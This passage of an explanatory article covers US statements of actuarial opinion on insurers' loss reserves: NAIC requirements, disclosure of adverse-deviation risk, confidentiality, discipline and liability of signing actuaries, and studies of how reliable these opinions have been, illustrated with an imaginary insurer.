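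The same drafts required actuaries to state whether there was a significant risk of material adverse deviation. Sweeny thought that stating there was no such risk came close to assuring readers "that nothing bad will happen". She expected actuaries to protect themselves with long explanations that would bury the useful parts. Broadie predicted boilerplate for the 80% of companies without problems. Purple conceded that boilerplate might increase, but he wanted to understand the companies that were in trouble or heading for it.

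The regulators kept the statement but added one word to soften it. Sclafane reported in *NAIC Moves On Actuarial Opinion Change* that the version the NAIC's actuarial task force approved that June had actuaries state whether they "reasonably" believed there was a significant risk. Sweeny still thought that answering no "almost sounds like a guarantee".

In the same vote, the task force dropped a proposal that a company officer certify the data as free of material inaccuracies. Purple said certification was more of an audit question and would have meant a lot of work for large groups. Actuaries only had to name the officer whose data they relied on. Under the 2026 changes, they can name any individual at the company.

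The rule on the risk statement has changed since 2010, when, according to the Actuarial Standards Board, the NAIC required actuaries to comment on the risk only if they considered it significant. Now they must always comment. This is an improvement, because under the old rule a reader couldn't tell whether a silent actuary had dismissed the risk or never considered it.

### The ban on general warnings

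Sweeny and Broadie were right to worry about boilerplate. A warning that courts, inflation or politics might raise the cost of claims is true of every insurer, and it gives the actuary an excuse if the estimate proves wrong. The early version of Standard No. 36 only exempted actuaries from writing such passages, according to a note on materiality by VFIC, a committee of the Casualty Actuarial Society. The NAIC's current instructions go further, stating that the paragraph on risk factors "should not include general, broad statements" about risks from economic changes, judicial decisions, regulation, or political and social forces. They also don't require the actuary to list every conceivable risk.

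The imaginary insurer's actuary would break the rule by writing that future court awards are uncertain. The actuary could comply by explaining that a backlog at the local court had slowed first-year payments, and by stating how far this could distort the estimate. A regulator could act on this, for example by asking what the claims department knew about the backlog.

The NAIC's draft guidance applies the same principle to company-specific risk factors. An actuary who sees none should say so outright. If there are any, the actuary should generally describe them as they were before the company took steps to control them, although those steps may affect the yes-or-no answer.

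Actuaries must also comment when a revision to past reserves is unusually large compared with surplus, and regulators won't accept "adverse development" as an explanation. The term means that past claims cost more than the insurer had reserved for them, so it only restates the problem. Regulators consider the relevant comments the most valuable part of the opinion. These comments are also the hardest part to standardize, and an actuary who wanted to be vague could probably do so even while giving company-specific details.

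Exhibit B, by contrast, is easy to compare across companies. It has 13 items for 2026, one fewer than before, because the NAIC removed a figure that insurers had reported inconsistently and regulators hardly used. The first seven are the actuary's name, relationship to the insurer, professional credential, type of opinion, materiality standard, answer on material adverse deviation, and the insurer's surplus. For the imaginary insurer, the last four of these would be R, $4 million, yes and $20 million. Most of the remaining items are amounts that deserve a separate look, such as reserves for asbestos and pollution claims, and any reduction in reserves for interest the insurer expects to earn before it pays claims.

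Insurers file both exhibits electronically, in a format that regulators can search. An analyst could, for instance, look for every company whose actuary answered yes and whose materiality standard was more than a fifth of its surplus.

### What is public and what is confidential

After the compromise of 2002, regulators still had a problem with timing. Insurers filed their opinions in March, but the report with the actuary's estimates wasn't due until May. Texas suggested that regulators get a short summary of the estimates in the meantime. US actuaries now prepare three documents, which for the imaginary insurer would look like this:

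| Document | Deadline | Readers | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of Actuarial Opinion | 1 March | Anyone | Carried reserve of $37 million, "reasonable", materiality standard of $4 million, "yes" |
| Actuarial Opinion Summary | Usually 15 March | The insurer and state regulators | Range of $35–45 million, point estimate of $39.1 million, carried reserve $2.1 million below it |
| Actuarial Report | 1 May, or within two weeks of a regulator's request | The board, management and regulators | The data, methods, assumptions and reasoning behind the estimates |

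The summary addresses Purple's complaint. Its purpose, according to the Texas Administrative Code, is to help the department identify insurers whose finances need further analysis. Under the NAIC checklist, an analyst who finds the carried reserve below the actuary's point estimate should work out how much the difference matters. For the imaginary insurer, the difference is $2.1 million, which is 10.5% of surplus, 5.7% of the carried reserve, and about half the materiality standard. This doesn't make the reserve deficient, but a regulator might want to know why management preferred the lower figure.

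Actuaries must also discuss repeated misses in the summary. If one-year adverse development exceeded 5% of the previous year's surplus in at least three of the past five years, the actuary must describe the main causes, including any management decisions that contributed. For an insurer with a surplus of $20 million, the threshold is $1 million. An insurer could cross it three times without a large miss in any single year. Repeated misses in the same direction are more suspicious than one large miss, because chance errors should go in both directions.

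A newly appointed actuary can't simply blame a predecessor for adverse development in previous years. *Property and Casualty Practice Note* (2008) offered sample wording in which the new actuary had read the earlier reports and explained why the development occurred.

The report is much fuller and must be detailed enough for another actuary in the same field to evaluate the work, from the original claims tables to the conclusions. It must compare this year's estimates with last year's and explain any material change. Regulators don't accept "actuarial judgment" as sufficient support for an assumption. The insurer must keep the report and the working papers for seven years, so examiners can return to them once many of the claims have settled.

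According to the American Academy of Actuaries, all jurisdictions require the summary from their own insurers, but not all have laws designed to keep it confidential, and a state may sometimes have to give it to an outside party. The draft guidance advises actuaries to send the summary to the company separately from the opinion, presumably so that nobody publishes it by mistake.

Because of this secrecy, policyholders and investors can't tell a reserve at the bottom of the range from one at the top. But regulators probably get franker estimates than actuaries would be willing to publish against their own clients. The benefit depends on regulators having the time and skill to use what they receive, which they often lacked in the 1980s.

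### What the board must hear

The actuary must report to the insurer's board of directors every year on the reserves that the opinion covers, and must make both the opinion and the full report available to the directors. The board's minutes must record that the actuary did so, and whether the presentation was in person, online or in writing. The actuary can present to a committee that reports directly to the board, such as the audit committee, instead of the full board.

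In the draft guidance, regulators strongly encourage actuaries to present their findings in person so that directors can discuss the risks with them. The accounts can show only one reserve figure, and even the actuary's own point estimate doesn't show how far the result might vary. Directors should therefore hear the actuary's view on the risk of material adverse deviation, where that risk comes from, and how large a shortfall they would consider material.

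At the imaginary insurer, the directors would learn that management had carried $2.1 million less than the actuary's point estimate and that a shortfall of more than a fifth of surplus was a significant risk. They would find it hard to claim afterwards that they hadn't been told. However, the instructions allow the actuary to report only in writing, and a director might not read the report.

### When an opinion is in error

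Under the NAIC's instructions, an opinion is "in error" if the actuary relied on data or other information that was factually incorrect on the date of the accounts, and would have withheld or materially changed the opinion had they known. Assumptions don't count as information for this purpose. An opinion is not in error merely because something happened after that date, or because actual results differ from the projection.

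Suppose the insurer's data file had left out $8 million of payments on year 3 accidents, so that the true first-year total was $58 million instead of $50 million. Chain ladder would then give $44.3 million of unpaid claims instead of $39.1 million. If the range moved up by the same amount, it would run from about $40 million to $50 million, so the carried reserve of $37 million would be deficient and the opinion would have been in error. If the file had been correct but a court ruling in March had doubled the cost of injury claims, the opinion would not have been in error, however short the reserve turned out to be.

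If an actuary determines that an opinion was in error, the insurer must require the actuary to notify the board or its audit committee in writing within five business days, with a summary of the findings. Once the insurer receives the amended opinion, it has five business days to forward it to the commissioner, who heads the state insurance department, and to give the actuary a copy of what it sent. If the actuary doesn't receive that copy in time, they have five more business days to tell the commissioner directly that an amended opinion exists, so the commissioner can learn of it even if management doesn't forward it.

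If an actuary discovers that a fact was wrong but can't immediately tell whether it changes the opinion, the actuary and the company must find out quickly. If the company doesn't provide corrected data and other support, including money for the work, within ten business days, the actuary should notify both the board and the commissioner. The instructions protect actuaries from liability for statements they make in good faith under these rules. The duty to notify covers only discoveries made between the date of the opinion and 31 December of the same year, when the next set of accounts falls due for a new opinion.

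There is a good case for excluding missed forecasts. If every miss were an error, nearly every opinion would need correcting. Actuaries could protect themselves by widening their ranges, which would make the opinion less useful because more carried reserves would pass. They might also refuse to give an opinion on the most uncertain kinds of insurance, where regulators need one most. The deadlines would also make little sense, because a forecast usually goes wrong gradually, over several years of payments, whereas an actuary can identify the day they learned that a data file was incomplete.

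The rule protects poor forecasts as well as unlucky ones, which is an obvious objection to it. If the imaginary insurer's last growth factor proved to be 1.3 instead of 1.1, the insurer would owe $67.3 million. The shortfall against its $37 million reserve would be $30.3 million, which is more than its surplus, so it would be insolvent. The opinion would still not be in error, because the factor was an assumption and the rule exempts assumptions, even if any competent actuary would have checked other insurers' data before trusting a factor from a single accident year.

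That complaint is fair if anyone treats the error rule as a test of quality. The rule works better as a guide to when an actuary must correct a published document. The next year's opinion, the report's comparison of old and new estimates, or the required comments on adverse development can still reveal a bad assumption, but all of these are slower than a five-day notice.

The definition also doesn't clearly cover mistakes that are neither false facts nor failed forecasts. For example, an actuary who makes an arithmetic error with correct data has arguably not relied on incorrect information. The regulators say in their draft guidance that a revised opinion may be appropriate in cases outside the definition, and that it would be "prudent" for a company to contact its regulator about such mistakes. They set no deadline for doing so.

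## What holds the signer to the standard?

An actuary could cut the imaginary insurer's chain ladder estimate of unpaid claims from $39.1 million to about $32 million by lowering the last growth factor from 1.1 to 1.05. The factor comes from a single accident year, so 1.05 is not absurd, and nobody could prove from the arithmetic that the actuary chose it to please management. Training, written standards, the threat of penalties and lawsuits, and the regulator's own checks all discourage actuaries from choosing a number for that reason, some much more strongly than others.

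### Who may sign

The NAIC's instructions for 2025, which the American Academy of Actuaries reprints in its law manual, require the signer to hold an accepted credential, belong to a professional body that takes part in the profession's disciplinary system, and meet the Academy's *Qualification Standards for Actuaries Issuing Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2021).

Signers normally qualify by passing exams. A Fellow of the Casualty Actuarial Society must have passed its exam on US regulation and financial reporting. An Associate, the lower grade, must have passed that exam and another on estimating policy liabilities. Fellows of the Society of Actuaries, another examining body, can qualify through its general insurance track. People who earned the casualty credentials before 2021 may substitute experience or continuing education for the exams, and a state commissioner can approve someone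 who doesn't otherwise qualify.

An exam can test whether a candidate knows how to calculate a growth factor, but it is harder to test whether the candidate would distrust one that came from a single year. The profession relies on a kind of apprenticeship for that. The American Academy of Actuaries requires at least three years of responsible, relevant experience, during which someone already qualified to sign the same type of opinion reviews the actuary's work. For opinions issued from 2010, the Academy also set a minimum of 30 hours of continuing education a year, including three on professionalism. Signers attest every year that they have met the current requirement, and the two examining societies make the attestations public. None of these requirements depends on how accurate the actuary's past estimates were.

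The insurer's board must appoint the actuary by 31 December of the year that the opinion covers. The actuary gives the directors a short account of his or her qualifications and experience, the board documents its review, and the insurer notifies the state commissioner within five business days of the appointment. From 2019 the actuary had to send the board this material every year, but the NAIC dropped the annual requirement in 2024. Directors are rarely experts in reserving, so they are more likely to notice a missing credential than weak judgment. The appointment probably helps more by giving the actuary direct access to the people above management.

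### Standards for data, opinions and communications

The profession's code of conduct requires actuaries to follow its standards of practice. For reserve opinions, the NAIC names Nos. 23, 36, 41 and 43 in particular. No. 43 governs the estimate itself.

The Actuarial Standards Board's Standard No. 23, *Data Quality* (2016), distinguishes a review from an audit. In a review, the actuary looks for obviously questionable or inconsistent values, while an audit systematically tests whether the data are accurate and complete. Actuaries should normally review the data, but they don't have to audit them or determine whether someone has falsified them. If a claims manager hid $8 million of payments and the remaining figures looked plausible, the actuary could sign a badly wrong opinion without breaking the standard.

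An actuary who doubts the data can ask for better data, arrange a deeper review, make adjustments and disclose them, or decline the work. The actuary may also compensate by widening the range of reasonable estimates. A wider range is honest about the uncertainty, but it perversely makes it easier for a reserve to be judged reasonable. Suppose poor records led the actuary to widen the imaginary insurer's range from $35–45 million to $33–47 million. A carried reserve of $34 million would now be reasonable, although it would have been deficient with good records.

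Standard No. 36, which covers the opinion itself, makes it harder to change the estimate quietly. If an actuary has changed methods or assumptions since the last opinion, and the change is likely to affect the estimate materially, the Actuarial Standards Board requires the actuary to disclose it in the opinion, which anyone can read. A new actuary who can't review the predecessor's work must disclose that the earlier methods are unknown. However, periodic updates to factors don't count as changes, so an actuary who moved the last factor from 1.1 to 1.05 after another year of payments could call it an update without disclosing it.

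Standard No. 41, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Communications* (2010), makes a person responsible rather than a firm. A communication should identify the responsible actuary, who may also name an employer but remains fully responsible. Actuaries are also responsible for every assumption in their report unless they disclose that someone else chose it. If management had supplied the factor of 1.05 and the actuary thought it clearly unreasonable, the actuary would have to name management as the source and disclose that judgment. Actuaries who aren't independent must also disclose that, unless it's already apparent.

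### How an actuary may depart from a standard

Under section 4.4 of No. 41, an actuary can depart from any of the standards and still comply with it, provided that the actuary discloses the nature, rationale and effect of the departure.

For example, under the test in No. 36, the imaginary insurer's actuary should answer yes on the risk of material adverse deviation. An actuary who thought the test misleading for this company could answer no and explain the departure, but under No. 36 that explanation goes in the actuarial report rather than the public opinion. A member of the public would see the no and might never learn that the usual test gives a yes.

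Standards need some flexibility because no single standard can fit every insurer, and a rigid one would sometimes force actuaries to use a method they knew to be wrong. But a determined actuary can find a rationale for almost anything. Disclosing the rationale at least lets another actuary challenge it, and an article from the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline warns actuaries to keep the materials they would need to defend a departure from a standard. The Actuarial Standards Board is revising ASOP No. 41 and took comments on a third draft until 1 June 2026 (*ASB Approves Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41*).

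### Who punishes an actuary?

The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline considers complaints against members of five US actuarial organizations. The profession is judging its own members. According to the board, a committee chaired by the president of the American Academy of Actuaries selects the board's members for three-year terms.

The chair and vice chairs can dismiss a complaint early. If a case goes further, the board investigates, holds a hearing, and then dismisses it, counsels the actuary or recommends a penalty. Only the organizations the actuary has joined can impose a penalty, and each decides separately. For example, the Academy suspended a pension actuary for five years in December 2021. The American Society of Enrolled Actuaries announced its own five-year suspension of him the following September (*Notice of Public Discipline*, 2022).

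The NAIC's definition of who may sign a reserve opinion requires membership of a participating organization, but not necessarily the Academy. Each organization makes its own disciplinary decisions, so if the Academy suspended a Fellow of the Casualty Actuarial Society and the Society took no action, that Fellow could apparently go on signing.

The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary of Activities* (2026) gives the outcomes of all its completed cases, apart from requests for advice:

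| Outcome | 1992–2025 | 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 432 | 1 |
| Dismissed with guidance | 121 | 5 |
| Counseled | 90 | 1 |
| Mediated | 12 | 0 |
| Private reprimand recommended | 7 | 0 |
| Public discipline recommended | 54 | 2 |

Only about one case in thirteen has led to a recommendation of public discipline. Five of the 24 cases open during 2025 concerned casualty actuaries, the group that includes most signers of reserve opinions. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Accountability* lists 41 public penalties since 1975. The Academy, which has about 21,000 members, has imposed five of them since January 2020 (three suspensions and two reprimands). It last expelled a member in December 2018.

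The most recent penalty shows what the profession punishes, although it didn't involve an insurer's reserves. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) suspended an actuary for a year over his valuation of a health fund's benefits for retired workers. He doubted his own qualifications, had not reviewed the relevant standards, and had copied a two-page template from a retired colleague who was not an actuary. He also assumed, without explaining why, that 50% of retirees would enroll a spouse, when data in his own report showed 61%. The findings concern his competence and his failure to disclose assumptions and departures from a standard, and don't depend on what the benefits eventually cost. The year before, the American Academy of Actuaries (2025) reprimanded an actuary whose documentation it found too poor for a qualified colleague to appraise the work.

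The small number of penalties is weak evidence that actuaries behave well, because it could also mean that few people are in a position to complain. The public can't read the actuarial report, and an insurer that got the low estimate it wanted has no reason to object. The code does require actuaries to report apparent material violations by colleagues if they can't resolve them.

The board may do more good by advising actuaries before they sign than by handling complaints afterward, though nobody can count the bad opinions its advice prevents. In 2025 it received 19 new complaints and answered 114 confidential requests for guidance, 37 of them about property and casualty work. Across all fields, actuaries asked what to do about a program manager who wanted changes to a report, executives who altered carefully developed assumptions, and pressure to ignore possible violations. One request concerned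 an actuary who had signed an opinion but wasn't responsible for most of the work behind it. An actuary who resists a manager can cite a senior colleague's advice and a rule that could end an actuary's career if broken.

### Lawsuits and the contracts that limit them

In the United States, an insurer harmed by a consulting actuary's careless work can sue for negligence or breach of contract. If the insurer fails, the official who winds it up can usually bring the claim instead. The claimant generally has to show that a competent actuary would have done better and that the difference caused the loss, so a bad outcome alone is not enough. For example, if management would have carried $37 million in reserves whatever the actuary wrote, a careless opinion may have cost the insurer nothing.

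Policyholders and investors have a weaker claim against the actuary. Rules vary by state, but many courts limit a professional's liability for negligence to the client and a small group who the professional knew would rely on the work. Actuaries therefore have a reason to define their readers narrowly. Standard No. 36 requires them to identify the opinion's intended users, and gives the board and the regulators as examples. Standard No. 41 lets them add wording that limits a document's distribution.

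Contracts can reduce the risk further. A consulting firm may cap damages at a fixed sum or a multiple of its fee, exclude lost profits, and require the insurer to cover claims by outsiders. Courts often refuse to enforce such terms in cases of fraud and sometimes gross negligence. Suppose the imaginary insurer paid $100,000 for its opinion under a contract with a $1 million cap. If careless work left the reserve $30.3 million short, the firm would owe the insurer about 3% of the shortfall.

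Without a cap, though, the firm would be risking perhaps three hundred times its fee. It might refuse difficult clients, charge far more, or fill the opinion with defensive caveats. A cap that is large relative to the fee still gives the firm a reason to check the work, even if it compensates almost nobody. An insurer rarely gains much by suing its own staff, so employees have less to fear from the courts and instead risk their jobs and credentials.

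### When an insurer replaces its actuary

Suppose the imaginary insurer's managers want to carry $33 million, the actuary won't accept less than $35 million, and the board replaces the actuary. The insurer must notify its home state's insurance department within five business days. Within ten more, it must send the commissioner a letter stating whether it had any disagreements with the former actuary in the past 24 months about the content of the opinion. These include disputes over the type of opinion, the risk of material adverse deviation, procedures, wording and data quality. The insurer must describe each one and how it ended, even if the actuary was satisfied with the result.

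In the same ten days, the insurer must ask the former actuary in writing for a letter stating whether they agree with its account and, if not, why. The actuary has ten business days to reply, and the insurer must forward the reply to the commissioner. The whole exchange could take five weeks. In its draft guidance for 2026, the NAIC explains that regulators want to hear about material differences between the actuary's final estimates and the carried reserve, not every comment on an early draft.

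These letters make it riskier to shop for a favourable opinion, because an insurer that dismisses an actuary over a $2 million disagreement has to tell its regulator about it, and the actuary can contradict the insurer's version. The successor must also use the public opinion to disclose any material changes in method. But the insurer can still sound out several candidates and appoint the most agreeable one. The former actuary's letter reaches the commissioner through the insurer, and a consultant who hopes for more work in the industry may prefer to keep it bland. No letter is required if the first actuary gives in and accepts $33 million, because the insurer hasn't replaced anyone.

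### How regulators read an opinion

State analysts work through a 14-step worksheet in the NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook* (2026), which regulators were revising in 2026. The first steps are mostly clerical. The analyst checks whether the board appointed a qualified actuary in time and whether the same person signed last year. If the actuary changed, the analyst checks whether the insurer sent the required letters. The analyst then confirms that the reserves in the opinion match the accounts and that the actuary evaluated the data.

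In later steps, the analyst compares the public opinion with the confidential summary. If the opinion has the letter R but the summary shows a carried reserve below the actuary's range, something is wrong. If the carried reserve is below the actuary's point estimate, the analyst also compares the shortfall with the insurer's risk-based capital, a measure of how much capital it needs for the risks it runs. The imaginary insurer's $2.1 million gap would be minor if the insurer could lose $12 million before the regulator had to act, but not if it could lose only $3 million.

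An analyst with doubts can request the full actuarial report. The worksheet then has further checks, including whether the report identifies how and when the actuary presented the analysis to the board.

An analyst could complete most of the worksheet without calculating a growth factor. It should catch a late appointment or two documents that disagree. It probably wouldn't catch a last factor of 1.05 that the actuary had used consistently, unless someone who understood reserving read the report and asked where the number came from.

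### Employees and consultants

The insurer pays the signer, who is either an employee of the company or its group (code E in Exhibit B) or a consultant (code C).

Employees know more about the business than consultants do. An employee who talks to the claims department every week may hear immediately that staff have started paying claims faster, while a consultant who visits twice a year has to ask the right question and get a truthful answer to find out. Employees can also raise a problem months before management decides what reserve to carry.

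But an employee's boss may be the person who wants the lower figure, and the employee's own bonus may depend on the resulting profit. Consultants have a milder version of the same problem. One with forty clients can afford to lose the imaginary insurer, while one who gets half their income from it depends on it almost as much as an employee does. Disclosure helps a reader discount the opinion, but the letter C doesn't distinguish these two consultants.

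Inside knowledge is a good reason for an employee to produce the estimate. It is a much weaker reason for the same employee to give the only signed judgment on whether management's reserve is reasonable. An outsider with full access to the data and the claims staff could learn most of what the employee knows, and might have seen the same problem at other insurers. The extra cost would be tolerable for all but small companies. (The NAIC already presumes hardship, and lets an insurer apply for an exemption, when an opinion would cost more than 1% of its surplus or 3% of its premiums, whichever is less. With a surplus of $20 million, the imaginary insurer would reach that point at $200,000 or below.)

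### Canada and the European Union

Canada also lets an employee serve as appointed actuary, but the federal Insurance Companies Act gives the post more power. The actuary values the policy liabilities rather than judging a figure that management chose. An actuary who finds a problem that seriously threatens the company's finances must report it in writing to senior executives, with a copy to the directors, and must send the report to the federal regulator if they don't take suitable action. An actuary who resigns or is removed must give the regulator a written explanation, and a successor must normally ask for it before accepting the job. This is stronger than the American exchange of letters because the explanation doesn't go through the insurer. The regulator also expects another actuary to review the appointed actuary's work periodically.

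The European Union's Solvency II directive, which has applied since 2016, requires each insurer to have an "actuarial function", a set of tasks rather than a named signatory. The people who perform it coordinate the calculation of reserves, compare past estimates with experience, and tell the board how reliable and adequate the reserves are. They need suitable mathematical knowledge and experience, but the directive doesn't require them to belong to an actuarial association or publish a signed opinion. Member states can add requirements. Ireland, for example, requires the head of the function to give its central bank an opinion on the reserves every year. Under the directive, the board remains responsible, and a policyholder may never learn the name of an actuary who worked on the estimate.

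## How reliable have signed reserve opinions been?

In November 2003 the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) published "Insurance Actuaries: A Crisis of Credibility". According to Mogel's *S&P Report Blasts Actuaries*, S&P analyst Steve Dreyer charged that actuaries were approving reserves that proved "wildly inaccurate". US property and casualty insurers had added $11.6 billion to their reserves in 2001 and $22 billion in 2002, and S&P expected more in 2003. By then, every state had required signed opinions for more than a decade.

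S&P excused $10.9 billion of the 2002 additions, which were for asbestos claims. The other $11 billion or so was for ordinary business such as car insurance and workers' compensation. Fitch, a rival agency, estimated that the industry's reserves were still up to $77 billion too low. In PropertyCasualty360's *Actuaries And Analysts Trade Barbs Over Reserve Deficiencies*, Fitch's Keith Buckley gave two main reasons for the shortfall, "cheating" and "being wrong". He used "cheating" to mean that managers smoothed their profits by carrying reserves at the low end of the range.

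Much of that cheating is compatible with a clean opinion. Chet Szczepanski, the chief actuary of Pennsylvania's insurance department, told the same publication that actuaries may choose the low end of a range if they consider it adequate.

### The profession's reply

The American Academy of Actuaries responded within days with a press release, *Standard & Poor's study on insurance actuaries "fundamentally flawed"* (2003). The Academy's spokesman, Rade Musulin, argued that actuaries had estimated reserves within reasonable ranges, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a volatile market had pushed losses beyond reasonable expectations. "Fraud should not be inferred from misfortune," he said. Dreyer replied that S&P had not meant to imply that actuaries had committed fraud.

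Misfortune explains only part of the shortfall. Reserves were also too low for accidents from 1998, whose cost the attacks could hardly have raised. In a letter printed in PropertyCasualty360's *Readers Sound Off On Actuarial Buzz*, the consulting actuary Susan Szkoda reported on eight of the ten largest workers' compensation insurers (the other two had already gone out of business). By the end of 2002, she wrote, their original reserves had proved 17% too low for accidents in 1998, 20% for 1999 and 12% for 2000.

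Paul Lacko, who edited the Casualty Actuarial Society's newsletter, wrote in The Actuarial Review (2004) that the agencies had "an entirely misguided notion" of what actuaries do and what a reserve opinion is. He argued that reserving actuaries are forecasters who depend on other people's forecasts of such things as interest rates and court decisions. No forecaster, in his view, can guarantee that a figure will be within a given distance of the right answer.

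We can't tell from S&P's totals whether the opinions were unreasonable when actuaries signed them. Lacko also wrote that actuaries hit close to the bull's eye "very often", but he gave no hit rate. The profession can't fairly claim credit for its hits unless someone also counts the misses.

The Society's president, Mary Frances Miller, conceded more in the same issue. When results deteriorate, she observed, insurers more often ask actuaries to approve reserves that fall within the range but below the actuary's best estimate. The result is a set of reasonable estimates whose sum is not reasonable. Suppose 100 insurers have the imaginary insurer's claims and its range of $35–45 million, and each passes by carrying $36 million. Together they hold $3.6 billion against central estimates of $3.91 billion. If the errors in those estimates are independent, they should largely cancel in the total,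 and a shortfall of $310 million would then be far outside any reasonable range for the group. A regulator reading one opinion at a time would see only that each insurer had received an R.

### Proposals for more backbone

By December 2004 the Society's board was considering several ways to "provide more backbone to the actuary", as Miller put it. Insurance Journal's *Actuaries Address Concerns Over Professions Integrity* (2004) lists peer review, regular meetings with the insurer's audit committee, a compulsory outside opinion, and certification to the federal securities regulator. Under two other proposals, which concerned accuracy directly, the profession would publish each signer's track record, and the disciplinary board would automatically investigate whenever adverse development passed a threshold.

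These were ideas under discussion, and no final recommendations from the Society have been found. A separate task force, which the American Academy of Actuaries set up in May 2005, produced the *Critical Review of the United States Actuarial Profession*. The task force concluded that actuaries needed a broader education and more attention from their disciplinary board, PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported.

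The current rules require actuaries to explain repeated misses in the confidential summary, but they include no public track record or automatic investigation. An automatic investigation would probably do harm, for the same reasons that treating every missed forecast as an error would. A track record seems more promising if it compares each signer with others who covered the same kind of insurance in the same year. Otherwise, it would mostly reward people for signing in good years.

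### Errors that insurers share

Good and bad years come in runs because of the underwriting cycle, in which insurers compete by cutting prices until they lose money, then raise them again. Reserve errors tend to follow this cycle. In another letter to PropertyCasualty360, Todd Bault, an actuary working as a stock analyst, estimated that the industry's average reserve error over 25 years was about zero, excluding asbestos and pollution claims. But he found long stretches of over- and under-reaction, and the shortfall at the end of 2002 was about as large as the one in the mid-1980s. He estimated one standard deviation of uncertainty for the whole industry at about $5 for every $100 of premium.

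A British working party also found clear evidence of a reserving cycle, according to The Actuarial Review, and investigated how actuaries could cause one by applying their methods mechanically. This could happen with the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method. Suppose the imaginary insurer cuts its prices by 20% and sells the same cover to the same drivers. Its premium falls from $100 million to $80 million, but it should still expect $75 million of claims. An actuary who still assumes that claims will take 75 cents of each premium dollar will use a prior of $60 million, which lowers the estimate of unpaid claims for the newest year from $29.5 million to $23.6 million. Competitors cut their prices at about the same time, so their actuaries can all make this mistake together.

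S&P suspected that managers as well as methods were to blame for inadequate reserves. In a 2004 follow-up report, covered by Claims Journal, it counted more than $40 billion of additions to commercial insurers' reserves over 2002 and 2003. It attributed "a good deal" of the error to deliberate earnings management. Dreyer thought that only regulators, investors and the actuarial profession acting together could end "cycle-driven reserving".

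Shared errors also make the record harder to interpret, because they make a thousand opinions equivalent to fewer than a thousand independent tests. If *n* insurers' errors all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent errors. With 1,000 insurers and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten independent errors. Bault's 25 years are also a small sample, since they contain only two big shortfalls.

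Szkoda's letter allows a rough comparison of reserves before and after opinions became compulsory. For accidents in 1982 to 1985, before most states required an opinion, the industry's original reserves proved between 11% and 21% too low by the end of 1990. Her eight insurers' shortfalls for 1998 to 2000 were between 12% and 20%. The groups differ, and the later shortfalls had only two to four years to emerge, compared with five to eight for the earlier ones. Still, the comparison shows no sign that signed opinions prevented the worst part of the cycle.

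### Do actuaries and auditors reduce under-reserving?

The best-known study of this question is Gaver and Paterson's *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management* (2001). Gaver and Paterson examined how 465 insurers later revised the reserves they had set in 1993, to test whether under-reserving by financially weak insurers depended on who had checked the figures. This under-reserving essentially disappeared when both the auditor and the actuary came from the Big Six, the six largest accounting firms of the time. Actuaries from other firms had less effect. Gaver and Paterson conjectured that Big Six actuaries insisted on higher reserves because they were more aware that the auditor might be sued.

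This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the signer's employer and incentives matter. Insurers choose their auditors and actuaries, so a weak insurer that wanted a low reserve may have avoided the strict firms. Opinions were already compulsory in 1993, so the study could compare kinds of signer but couldn't measure the effect of having one. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's auditor generally can't also supply its actuarial services. This rule is meant to protect the auditor's independence, but it also removes any benefit that came from having one firm do both jobs.

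Other research on outside checks is mixed. *Reserve Management and Audit Committee Characteristics* cites a study of auditors (Petroni and Beasley, 1996) and one of regulators (Gaver and Paterson, 2004) as showing that both groups are generally ineffective at detecting or reducing reserve manipulation. But Willie Reddic, Jill Bisco and Kayla Booker found that insurers reported more conservative reserves after a state financial examination, according to Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022). An examination involves much more than reading a signed opinion, so it may have effects that the opinion lacks.

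No study seems to have tested whether the 1990 rule itself made reserves more accurate. A study could compare states that had required opinions before 1990 with states that had not. If the rule worked, reserves should have improved more in the states that were new to it. The test would be weak, since many insurers operate in several states and the older rules let unqualified officers sign. Today, almost the only insurers left for comparison are the tiny ones that are exempt.

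### Does a "yes" predict a shortfall?

The actuary's answer on the risk of material adverse deviation is easier to test, because it is public and comes with a dollar threshold, called the materiality standard. In *RMAD Disclosures in the Statement of Actuarial Opinion*, Brandt, Ahlgrim and Fears (2016) collected 1,002 opinions on the 2013 accounts of insurers with at least $20 million of premium and checked whether adverse development during 2014 exceeded each actuary's standard.

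| Answer for 2013 | Insurers | Exceeded the standard in 2014 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 337 | 34 | 10.1% |
| No | 665 | 15 | 2.3% |
| All | 1,002 | 49 | 4.9% |

An insurer whose actuary answered yes was about four and a half times as likely to exceed the standard as one whose actuary answered no, and actuaries had answered yes in 34 of the 49 cases where an insurer exceeded it. Nine out of ten yes answers were not followed by a material shortfall within the year. Those answers were not failures, because a yes only means that the risk is significant, and many claims take far longer than a year to develop.

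It's less clear how much the actuary's judgment adds. Someone who knew only an insurer's lines of business and its threshold might have predicted the shortfalls almost as well, and the comparison doesn't adjust for either. Actuaries answered yes for 49% of workers' compensation specialists, compared with 30% of insurers outside the main liability lines. If every actuary had set the threshold at 5% of surplus, 11.6% of the insurers would have exceeded it, compared with 2.5% at 25% of surplus. The test also covers just one year, and some of the companies belong to the same groups, so their results aren't independent.

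Of the 15 insurers whose adverse development exceeded the standard after a "no", ten received another "no" the following year. In one case, the actuary answered "no" for 2013 because the carried reserve plus a threshold of 20% of surplus was above the top of the range. Adverse development then exceeded 20% of surplus in both 2014 and 2015, but the actuary did not answer "yes" until the 2015 opinion. In another case, the shortfall exceeded a threshold of 10% of reserves but was harmless because it was only 4.1% of surplus.

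Brandt reviewed opinions from insurers that had apparently exceeded their thresholds and found only one that mentioned it. In *RMAD Disclosures in the Statement of Actuarial Opinion*, Fears, Brandt and colleagues (2016) later asked a seminar of actuaries whether opinions should include a retrospective test. Opinions should include one, because a single line could report last year's answer, last year's threshold and what happened, and readers could then follow the record without collecting a thousand documents.

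### Who gives the warnings

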